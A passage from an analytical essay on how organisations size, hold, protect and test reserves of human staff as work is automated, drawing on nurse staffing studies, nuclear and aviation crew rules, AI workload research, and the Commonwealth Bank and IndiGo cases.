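The flat stretch below the tipping point may not apply to reviewers either. Nurses have several buffers to use up before the sickest patients suffer, but reviewers mostly cope by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, some risky drafts already went unchecked at 62% utilisation. An operation can look for its own tipping point by comparing the share of known errors that people miss at different loads. Kuntz and colleagues similarly suggest using frequent, less serious harms such as medication errors, because a single department has too few avoidable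 deaths to show a pattern.

The general mechanism probably carries over, since many operations cope by using overtime, postponement and goodwill, and can exhaust all of them in the same week. The case for pooling carries over only in part. The 34% figure is based on the hospitals' real daily patient counts, so it already allows for winters when hospitals across a whole region filled at once, but review teams that depend on the same software can be hit together much more often.

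Unlike an emergency ward, an automated operation can often slow its own intake. But a ward usually fills over days, which gives the hospital time to phone for extra nurses. A faulty update can leave a robotaxi desk short-staffed within minutes, which may be too soon for extra staff to be called in.

### How many people to hold

Operations researchers size a reserve with a rule usually explained through a newspaper seller, who loses money on unsold copies and also loses sales by running out:

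share of periods to cover = shortage cost / (shortage cost + idle cost)

The idle cost is what a person costs for an hour when they aren't needed. The shortage cost is the harm from being one person short for an hour, minus the pay saved. If an idle hour costs $60 and an hour of shortage costs $1,140 (illustrative figures), the operation should have enough people in 1,140/(1,140 + 60), or 95%, of periods and accept a shortage in one period out of 20.

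The rule comes from comparing the cost of the last person added with what they are worth. Over 100 hours, that person is idle for 95, which costs $5,700, and prevents a shortage in the other five, which is also worth $5,700. Everyone added earlier was needed more often and so was worth more than they cost, while anyone added later would be worth less than they cost.

To turn the percentage into a number of people, the operation needs a record of how many it needed in each hour. Suppose 21 people were enough in 83% of hours, 27 in 95% and 40 in 99%. The table shows how the answer depends on the harm from one missing person for one hour, before subtracting the $60 of pay:

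| Harm per missing hour | Share of hours to cover | People to hold |
|---|---|---|
| $360 | 83% | 21 |
| $1,200 | 95% | 27 |
| $6,000 | 99% | 40 |
| $60,000 | 99.9% | not known |

The rule works well for an operation like a help desk, which has frequent shortages and can estimate their cost. It is unreliable where shortages are rare and very harmful. An operation can easily misjudge the harm of a delayed ambulance by a factor of five, and here that error raises the answer from 27 people to 40.

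The demand record also has little data on the rare peaks that the rule depends on most. Covering 99.9% of hours requires estimating the level that demand exceeds in only about nine hours a year. Those hours may all come from one incident, and a lucky year may have no incidents at all. An operation that has never had a blackout has no data on how many people it would need to handle one.

Another weakness is that the rule assumes each missing person adds the same cost. Being one person short may only slow a desk down, while being ten short may start an overload that keeps getting worse. In that case, the average cost of past shortages, most of them small, is a poor guide to the cost of a large one.

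The rule also includes only the costs that somebody enters. If the operator bears 30% of the $1,200 and strangers bear the rest, it enters $360 and holds 21 people instead of 27. The arithmetic is correct, so checking it will not reveal the problem. A regulator or a board has to decide whose losses count.

Where the harm is rare and large, it is safer to start from a specific event that the operation must survive, such as the loss of one site or 300 cars at traffic signals that have lost power, and work out how many people would be needed and how soon. The rule is then useful mainly as a check on how much an hour of shortage would have to cost to justify the reserve. If that figure is $60,000, managers can debate whether a shortage would really cost that much.

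### Five ways to hold the reserve

The same number of people can cost very different amounts depending on where they are when nobody needs them.

| Form | Main cost | Time until it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-present staff | Full pay in every hour | Seconds to minutes | Other work fills their time, or they lose concentration |
| On-call reserve | Standby pay, and a higher rate when called | Often half an hour or more | They arrive after the harm, or too few of them answer |
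| Redeployable staff | Training for two jobs, and the work they drop | Minutes | Their own work surges too |
| Pooled staff | Shared systems and access, sometimes travel | Minutes, or hours if anyone has to travel | One event hits every member of the pool |
| Load shedding | The work refused or delayed | Seconds if automated | The refused work was urgent, or comes back as a repeat request |

Suppose an operation needs ten extra people 5% of the time. Keeping them on shift around the clock at $60 an hour costs about $5.3 million a year. Keeping them on call costs about $1.7 million, if they receive $15 an hour for standing by and a further $90 an hour when called. At these rates, on-call staff are cheaper unless the operation needs them more than half the time.

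Reserve staff take half an hour to start, which changes the comparison. If each episode lasts four hours, they miss an eighth of it. At $1,200 of harm per missing person per hour, that adds about $660,000 a year. The total is then $2.4 million, still less than half the cost of staff on shift. If each episode lasts 20 minutes, they miss all of it, and the operation suffers $5.3 million of harm a year in addition to paying for the reserve.

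The best size of a reserve depends on its form. With four-hour episodes, each hour in which the operation needs an on-call person costs $240: $90 in pay and $150 in harm before they start work. Someone needed in more than about 19% of hours should be on shift, and someone needed in between 1.6% and 19% of hours should be on call. Below 1.6%, neither is worth paying for, and the operation has to rely on load shedding. The cheaper on-call reserve makes it worthwhile to cover about 98% of hours instead of 95%.

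Redeployable staff can be cheaper still, because they do useful work while they wait. When they are called away, the organization loses the value of the work they drop, and it can easily underestimate that loss if several teams count the same people as their reserve. If a claims department and a fraud team have each promised to lend the other six people, each will have six fewer than it expects on a day when both are busy.

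### Temporary nurses who do not come

A manager might take the German estimate as a reason to cut the permanent team and rely on flexible staff. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond ratios*, tested that idea in a simulation based on 81 wards in three English hospitals. They compared three permanent rosters. The standard roster matched average demand, a lean one matched 80% of the average, and a generous one covered demand on 90% of days. Under all three, a ward that was short of nurses could borrow them from another ward or request temporary ones.

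The hospital that supplied the figures filled less than half of its short-notice requests for staff. At that rate, the lean roster cut staff costs by 10.8% compared with the standard roster but raised deaths by 8.3%. Most of the saving came from shifts that stayed understaffed. The generous roster cost 5.5% more than the standard one and reduced deaths by 4.5%. After counting the savings from shorter hospital stays, it cost £8,653 per life saved. If the effect of low staffing on deaths is at the bottom of its plausible range, the cost is nearer £27,000.

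With an unlimited supply of temporary nurses, the lean roster saved only 1.6%, because the hospital was now paying for the nurses it had previously gone without. An earlier simulation by the same research group, *Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing*, found that the lean roster still left more than 17% of patient shifts understaffed when the supply was unlimited, compared with 8% or less under the other rosters. One reason is that the simulation assumed temporary staff were less productive.

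Borrowing nurses from other wards works less well when every ward is thinly staffed, because few have anyone to spare. Wards with generous rosters have nurses to lend, and those who aren't borrowed still improve care on their own ward.

These results are compatible with the German ones, because Kuntz and colleagues added flexible staff to the existing team, while in the lean roster, flexible staff replaced part of it. The practical difference is that staff who receive standby pay have promised to come, while those on a list of agency phone numbers have not. An operation that wants to include on-call staff in its reserve should count only the share who start on time.

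### Six operators for twelve reactors

Regulators face the same choice when a company wants to run something dangerous with fewer people. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed a reactor's senior operator to be on call as long as another licensed operator was at the controls, according to its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2024). In 1983 the NRC began requiring a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift at all times.

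Those numbers were meant for large reactors. NuScale Power, which designs small ones, proposed that six licensed operators run up to 12 reactors from one control room. The standard staffing table covers at most two reactors per control room, and a separate clause requires a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, so 12 reactors would need at least 12 operators. The NRC accepted six in its *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) and wrote the alternative into the rule, so future plants using the design need no exemption.

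The reactor design explains much of the reduction. After an accident, the plant needs no emergency diesel generators or pumps to inject water into the core, and the reactors sit in a shared pool that absorbs their heat, so operators have fewer urgent tasks. Six operators are enough only if that remains true when one event affects all 12 reactors at once, the kind of event that overwhelmed the robotaxi desk.

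For newer designs, the NRC's draft guidance of October 2024 replaces fixed staffing numbers with a test. The applicant proposes a minimum crew and has to show, by analysing the operators' workload, that this crew can keep the plant safe in every mode of operation. The draft does not require a dedicated engineering adviser on each shift, but the plan has to state where the engineering help is, how quickly it will respond and what plant information it can see. The guidance accompanies the Part 53 licensing rule, and the agency announced the final version of that rule on 25 March 2026 (Marshall and Camacho, 2026, *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*).

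### The second pilot, asleep

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considered a similar request and reached the opposite conclusion. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot of a large airliner fly alone for long periods of the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA judged the proposal by whether it could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. Its research concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits.

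The sleeping pilot is an on-call reserve who is fully qualified and a few steps away, but who may still take over too late. EASA's concerns include sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, and the possibility that the pilot at the controls becomes incapacitated, in which case something else has to notice and wake the sleeping pilot. The proposal kept the second pilot's job of taking over when called but lost the job of cross-checking, which a sleeping pilot can't do.

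EASA paused its research on single-pilot operations in June 2025, AIN reported in *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the agency will not reconsider until cockpits have systems that help manage workload and monitor the pilot's health, among other things.

Both regulators required proof that the smaller crew was safe enough, rather than relying on the sizing rule or estimating the cost of an hour without an operator. This approach avoids the rule's weakness with rare disasters, but it favours the existing crew size, even if that size was never right. The NRC acknowledges this problem in its draft guidance, which warns that the old table could require too many operators as well as too few.

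### When unused capacity is waste

Some unused capacity is waste, and an organisation that defends all of it will find it harder to protect the part that matters. Capacity that cannot arrive in time is the easiest waste to identify. The on-call reserve in the earlier example costs $1.7 million a year and does nothing to help in 20-minute episodes. An organisation can check for this by comparing the time people take to start useful work with the time until the harm is done.

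People who lack the skill or authority to act are also not a useful reserve, however quickly they arrive. Ten extra reviewers who cannot read the language of the files, or who must ask a manager before stopping a payment, increase the reported headcount but not the number of people who can act. It is often better to give them the skill or authority they lack than to cut them, since giving ten people permission to stop a payment costs far less than hiring ten others.

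A reserve can also fail together with the thing it backs up. A second review team can't help during an outage if it logs in through the system that has failed. This weakness is hard to notice because the reserve may work perfectly on ordinary days. Listing what the main operation and the reserve each need, such as power, login, network and supplier, will usually reveal what they share.

The last kind of spare capacity works as intended but protects against a delay that is harmless and reversible. If a refund request can wait until tomorrow without harming the customer, nobody needs to be on standby to handle it tonight. The operation still needs enough capacity for its average load, and it should check that delays do not grow from a day to a month.

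A reserve has to pass all of these tests, and a high mark on one doesn't make up for failing another. Scoring systems can hide a failed test when they average the results. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a protocol for deciding which human roles a company should keep. It includes a resilience score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that automating the role is riskier. The score is a weighted average of how hard recovery would be, how badly the system would handle new threats, and how many other automated systems depend on it. The company keeps the human role if the score is 0.70 or more.

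In their example, automating a loan-approval role would leave no manual fallback and little ability to detect new threats, and three other systems would depend on it. The role still passes on resilience, with a score of 0.61, because the protocol averages the answers. Other parts of the protocol can still require human supervision, and in a British version of the example the regulatory score does so. But on resilience alone, a bank could automate a role that nobody could then do by hand. The researchers present the weights as expert judgement and have applied the protocol only to stylised cases. The protocol is useful as a list of questions, provided that a bad enough answer to any one of them can rule out automation.

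## Keeping spare capacity from being used up, and testing that it works

A reserve can pass all of these tests when an organisation approves it and be gone two years later without anyone having decided to remove it. The organisation sees the reserve's cost in its budget every month but benefits from it only during a disturbance, which may be years away.

Suppose a reserve costs $100,000 a month, a serious disturbance happens once every three years on average, and each disturbance costs $8 million more without the reserve (illustrative figures). Keeping the reserve costs $1.2 million a year and avoids an average loss of about $2.7 million a year, so it is worth having. But a manager who abolishes it has about an even chance of getting through the next two years without a disturbance, in which case the accounts will show a saving of $2.4 million and no loss.

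### How small savings add up

In the 1990s the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how organisations drift towards accidents through many such savings. He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, more work than its staff will accept, and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways of working to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards accidents, even if nobody is reckless. People can read the budget and feel the workload, but they often discover the safety boundary only by crossing it. Extra layers of protection can hide the drift, because losing one has no visible effect while the others still work.

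The queueing formulas show how this could happen on a review desk. Suppose 100 reviewers handle six-minute cases, with enough work to keep 80 of them busy. Over several years the company removes ten reviewers, one at a time. The average wait rises from less than a second to about seven seconds. Nobody notices, so each cut seems to prove that the post was unnecessary. Then a software fault adds enough work for another 15 people. The original 100 reviewers would have kept the average wait under a minute. The remaining 90 fall further behind every hour, and by the end of an eight-hour shift 400 cases are waiting and a new case waits 27 minutes.

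David Woods, who studies resilience at Ohio State University, makes the stronger claim that organisations use any new capacity to do more work, or to work faster, until they are close to their limit again. This is often called the law of stretched systems. Rayo and Saurin cite a book he co-wrote when they warn that other projects absorb a fixed reserve. In the slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) recommends preserving "capacity for maneuver" and adapting before a system is saturated, since little room to adapt is left afterwards.

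If Woods is right, software that saves time will not leave anyone with spare time unless somebody protects it. But his "law" is better understood as a tendency, because it has exceptions. When demand for cars fell, for example, the managers at NUMMI kept their spare workers and gave them training and maintenance to do. Evidence is needed to establish how strong the tendency is with AI.

### What happened to the time AI saved

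*AI Is Increasing Workload, Not Reducing It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) reports on an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Between April and December 2025, the researchers observed work in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 in-depth interviews.

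Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers began writing code. People sent prompts during lunch, in meetings and while waiting for files to load. They also kept several tasks going at once and frequently checked what the AI had produced in the background. One engineer said he had expected to save time and work less, but "you don't work less".

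The engineers also had to review, correct and finish the code that colleagues in other jobs were now producing with AI. They gave much of this help in chat messages or at someone's desk, so a record of formal reviews would not have included it. Employees took on work that might previously have justified hiring someone. A finance department would probably count that as a saving, although part of it came out of the engineers' time.

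The study is good evidence that saved time can be used up without an order from management. It cannot show how often this happens, since it covers only one company. The research is also still in progress, and the published accounts describe no comparison group, so some of the extra work may have had other causes. The researchers warn of burnout and poorer judgement but report no measurements of either. In an interview with Counts for Berkeley's business school, Ye said that people spoke of momentum when describing individual tasks but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. A survey that asks only whether the tool is helpful would miss this overall strain.

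Companies can also fill saved time on purpose. The software company that He and colleagues studied had set out to double its developers' output, so any time AI saved was already committed to more work.

In other cases, automation may not save any time. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced developers working on their own large projects were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19% is probably out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason not to cut staff based on how much time people say they save.

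Rohde argues that AI output makes it look as if an organisation has replaced a capability when it has replaced only the visible product. Pay is among a firm's most visible costs, so the firm sees the saving from cutting staff at once, but it notices the loss of people who understand the system when something breaks. The paper is a synthesis with no new data, and its causal chain is plausible but not demonstrated.

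### Forty-five jobs and a voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, 45 of them were customer service roles that the bank planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its inquiries line. The bank said the bot was reducing how many calls reached people. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that, according to staff, calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

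The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the 45 cuts. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the workers choose between staying, moving within the bank and taking redundancy. According to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), the Australian Financial Review reported that the bank also admitted that workloads had risen.

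Both accounts of the calls could be true. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 calls a day and a bot takes over 150 of them. If the total then rises to 1,200 and the bot still handles 150, staff have 1,050 calls to answer. That is 50 more than before the bot arrived, but 150 fewer than they would have without it.

The bank seems to have reversed its decision before most of the workers left, since they could still choose to stay in their current roles, although the case is often described as one of cuts that went too far. If so, the overtime was a sign that the team had no room for the cuts, rather than a result of them. The bank has not explained which considerations it overlooked, and the details of the overtime come from a union with an interest in protecting jobs. The most worrying detail, if accurate, is that team leaders were answering phones, because they, like Toyota's team leaders, would otherwise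 be free to deal with a problem.

### IndiGo's rosters

The case of IndiGo, India's largest airline, is better documented. India introduced stricter limits on pilots' working hours in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November 2025, to prevent fatigue. The aviation minister told parliament that the airline had promised to comply fully and had confirmed that it was ready for its winter schedule (Naidu, in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*). Between 3 and 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers.

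The regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), appointed a committee of inquiry. The New Indian Express' *DGCA slaps IndiGo with Rs 22 crore fine for massive flight disruptions* quotes the committee's finding that the airline had designed rosters "to maximise duty periods", with "minimal recovery margins". The airline relied increasingly on long duties, on flying crews as passengers to where it needed them, and on swapping aircraft between flights. The committee also blamed poor preparation for the new rules, weak software support and management failures. A government official quoted by The Federal said the crew buffer in December was zero.

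Without spare pilots, any cut in the hours that pilots may fly leaves an airline short. On 5 December, IndiGo operated only 706 flights, about a third of the 2,100 to 2,200 a day that it flew after recovering. A modest shortage can grow this much because a cancelled flight leaves an aircraft and a crew in the wrong city for the next one.

IndiGo disputed that the cause was so simple. Its first reply to the regulator described a "compounding effect of multiple factors" that nobody could have foreseen, according to Business Today (2025). The airline also said in that reply that it could not yet identify the exact cause. After the findings, its board promised to take appropriate measures and said a review of the airline's resilience was under way. In July 2026 the airline was still calling the disruption an isolated event, according to IANS's *CCI seeks public comments on IndiGo offer* (2026).

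The date of the new rules was foreseeable, even if the combination of events may not have been. Other airlines were subject to the same rules, and the minister told parliament that they were operating smoothly. The regulator had a stake in the explanation too, since it had supervised the introduction of the rules. On balance, the committee's account is more convincing, though it does not show how much each failing contributed.

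The fine was 222 million rupees, which an official described as the most the regulator could impose. IndiGo (2026) told investors that it had set aside about 5.8 billion rupees for the disruption, covering the fine, compensation, vouchers and care for stranded passengers. The fine was less than 4% of that amount, which excludes the fares IndiGo lost. Nobody has published what an adequate crew buffer would have cost, so it is unclear whether the thin rosters had saved more in earlier years than the disruption cost.

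The recovery closely fits Rasmussen's picture. To get IndiGo flying again, the regulator relaxed the new limits on its pilots' hours until 10 February. The airline had no spare pilots, so it covered part of the shortage by drawing on a margin meant to prevent fatigue.

### A minimum that somebody owns

When the minimum is written down, people can see that a cut below it was a decision. The minimum should describe people who can act, not a headcount or a budget. An example is "twelve people who may stop a payment, able to start within ten minutes, at every hour of the week", which someone can check on a Sunday night. The official quoted by The Federal gave figures of this kind for IndiGo in February: a 3% crew buffer and standby crews of at least 15%. The airline also had 7.2 complete crews per aircraft, up from fewer than six, though the increase may partly reflect a smaller schedule.

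The minimum spare capacity needs a named owner who can refuse requests to borrow from it and whose bonus does not depend on the money saved by reducing it. At IndiGo, India's aviation regulator, the DGCA, held individuals responsible only after operations had failed. It ordered the airline to relieve a senior vice president of his operational duties and warned its chief executive and chief operating officer.

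Owners also come under pressure to cut spare capacity, particularly if competitors hold less. A legal minimum helps by binding every domestic competitor equally, but companies will still contest it. The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026) reports that the airline's co-founder, Rahul Bhatia, fears the duty rules may make Indian airlines less competitive. He may be right about the cost, since foreign airlines under looser rules would not bear it. Managers can also easily come to treat the minimum as a target and everything above it as surplus.

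### A cap on routine work

A cap on operational work also protects spare staff time. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, may spend at most 50% of their time on operational work such as tickets, on-call duty and manual tasks. The rest is for engineering projects that make the services more reliable. When a team exceeds the cap, it can pass the excess work back to the developers who built the service.

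Suppose eight engineers work a total of 320 hours a week, with tickets and manual tasks capped at 160. If those tasks need 200 hours, the developers take back 40, which gives them a reason to fix the software that causes the work. If nobody took on the excess, the cap would only produce a backlog or unrecorded overtime.

The 50% cap is a management rule rather than a measured optimum. Engineers spend the protected half of their time on projects, so it works as a reserve only if those projects can wait. A project with a fixed deadline can use up the reserve just as a ticket can. The informal help that Ranganathan and Ye observed would also have to count towards the cap, or engineers could spend most of the week fixing colleagues' code and still appear to be under it.

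### Slowing the automation when people run short

A minimum level of spare capacity is easiest to ignore on a busy day, so software can enforce it. Twenty reviewers who take six minutes a case can handle 200 cases an hour. If the organisation wants a fifth of their time free, it sets the software to release no more than 160 cases an hour. When four reviewers leave to deal with an incident, the limit falls to 128, because 160 cases would take up all the time of the 16 who remain.

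The DGCA did something similar by hand after the collapse, when it cut IndiGo's winter schedule by 10%, as Rediff's *Enough pilots to ensure stable ops, says IndiGo* (2026) notes. If the airline had cut its own schedule in November, it would have lost some fares, but passengers would have had weeks to rebook instead of learning at the airport that their flights were cancelled.

An automatic limit can also go wrong. Woods's slides summarise a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that automatic protections can fail and make the crew's job harder. The system should therefore show staff when the limit is active and why. A manager must be able to lift the limit when delay is the greater danger, but must sign for the decision and set a time for it to expire. Otherwise someone will lift the limit during the first busy week and leave it off.

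### Savings that have to wait

The last protection is a rule that nobody may count a saving from automation until the operation has come through a disturbance without the people it would replace. Until then, they stay on the payroll, do work they can drop, and step in only if the operation fails. If 45 people each cost $80,000 a year, waiting six months costs $1.8 million. The wait lets the organisation find out whether it still needs these people before it loses them and has to recruit and train replacements.

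A serious disturbance may not come for years, so a realistic test has to count instead, and it needs a deadline. Otherwise the rule becomes a way to avoid ever cutting anything. The terms should also specify what the operation must get through, such as its busiest month and a day without the bot.

IndiGo is now under a version of this arrangement. The regulator required a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, and Business Today (2026) reports that the regulator will release the money in stages as the airline completes certified reforms, including in its staffing plans. The release therefore depends on proof rather than promises, although a certificate that a reform is complete is weaker proof than good performance during a difficult week.

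### Taking something away on purpose

The most direct test of a reserve is to remove what it is supposed to replace. For example, an operation with three sites can move all the work off one of them. It makes sense to start at a quiet hour, but that tests only whether the work can be moved. Sites that are each 30% busy at 4 am will pass even if at noon they are above the 67% limit for three sites.

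Taking an automated checker away from reviewers for an hour tests the whole desk, including its staffing, queue and authority, as well as individuals' ability to find errors. The checker can keep running where the reviewers can't see it, so that a supervisor can hold back any dangerous case they approve.

To test whether its remote assistance desk can handle a surge, a robotaxi company could replay the requests from an earlier blackout, marked so that no answer reaches a real car. The useful measurements are how long staff take to notice that the requests share a cause, how long the queue gets, and how long real requests wait during the test. The test should start small and stop if a real request waits beyond a set limit.

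An on-call reserve should be tested with unannounced calls, including at night and on holidays. If eight out of ten people start work on time after one call, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Six calls with the same result narrow the range to between about 68% and 89%. The range narrows somewhat less if the same problem, such as a phone fault, delays several people at once. Each call means extra pay and lost sleep, and where the law limits working hours, it may make someone unavailable the next day.

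All of these tests should measure the time from the start of the disturbance to the first useful action. Suppose a payment system starts sending wrong payments at 2:00. An alert appears at 2:04, and a supervisor calls the reserve at 2:12. Someone answers at 2:20, gets a working login at 2:41 and stops the first wrong payment at 2:47. The on-call record shows a response in eight minutes, but wrong payments went out for 47 minutes. Doubling the reserve would not shorten that time, but a login that worked immediately would save up to 21 minutes.

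A promise can set a target for the wrong thing, as IndiGo's proposal to India's competition authority does. The airline offers to convene a crisis group online within 15 minutes of a large disruption and in person within an hour, but it sets no deadline for finding a crew. The promise also applies only when the disruption affects more than 30% of a day's planned capacity, and it excludes causes such as bad weather, technical failures and regulatory restrictions. Lawyers could argue over whether the last exclusion covers a disruption that followed new duty rules.

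A failed test needs a consequence, such as a tighter limit on the automation until the team passes. The failure should not count against the staff who took part, or people will schedule the next test for when it is easiest to pass.

### Warning signs in ordinary records

Between tests, records that most operations already keep can show a reserve shrinking. None of them proves it, because each has innocent explanations.

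| Change in the records | What it may mean | What else could explain it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time per review | Reviewers are hurrying | Easier cases, better tools, more experience | Recheck a random sample with no time limit |
| Fewer overrides | Reviewers no longer question the software | The software has improved | Look for errors in approved cases |
| More overtime | Routine work has filled the reserve | A seasonal peak, vacancies, staff who want the pay | Compare with the same month last year |
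| Team leaders doing routine work | Nobody is free to respond | A brief absence, or keeping in practice | Record their free hours each week |
| Postponed drills | The team has no time to spare | A real incident took the drill's place | Count postponements in a row |
| Longer shifts and last-minute swaps | The schedule has no room for recovery | Bad weather, equipment under repair | See whether they continue in a calm month |

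A fall in overrides is the hardest change to interpret, because it can mean that the software has improved or that reviewers are checking less carefully. Suppose the review desk handles 2,000 decisions a day, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers overturn 80 a day one year but only 50 a day the next. If the software now makes fewer mistakes and reviewers are as careful as before, errors among the approved cases should have fallen. If the software still makes 100 mistakes a day and reviewers are catching fewer of them, those errors have risen from 20 a day to 50. A random sample of approved cases, like the one suggested earlier for cases that skip review, can show which has happened if it is large enough. If reviewers have become less careful, 1,000 approved decisions would contain about 26 errors, up from ten.

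Several signs that change together soon after a cut deserve more weight than any one of them. At IndiGo, the long duties, repositioned crews and aircraft swaps were all in the airline's own rosters. A postponed drill deserves particular attention because the usual reason is that everyone is too busy. A team that cannot find two hours for a planned exercise is unlikely to find them during a failure, so the owner of the minimum should treat the drill as failed after two postponements in a row.
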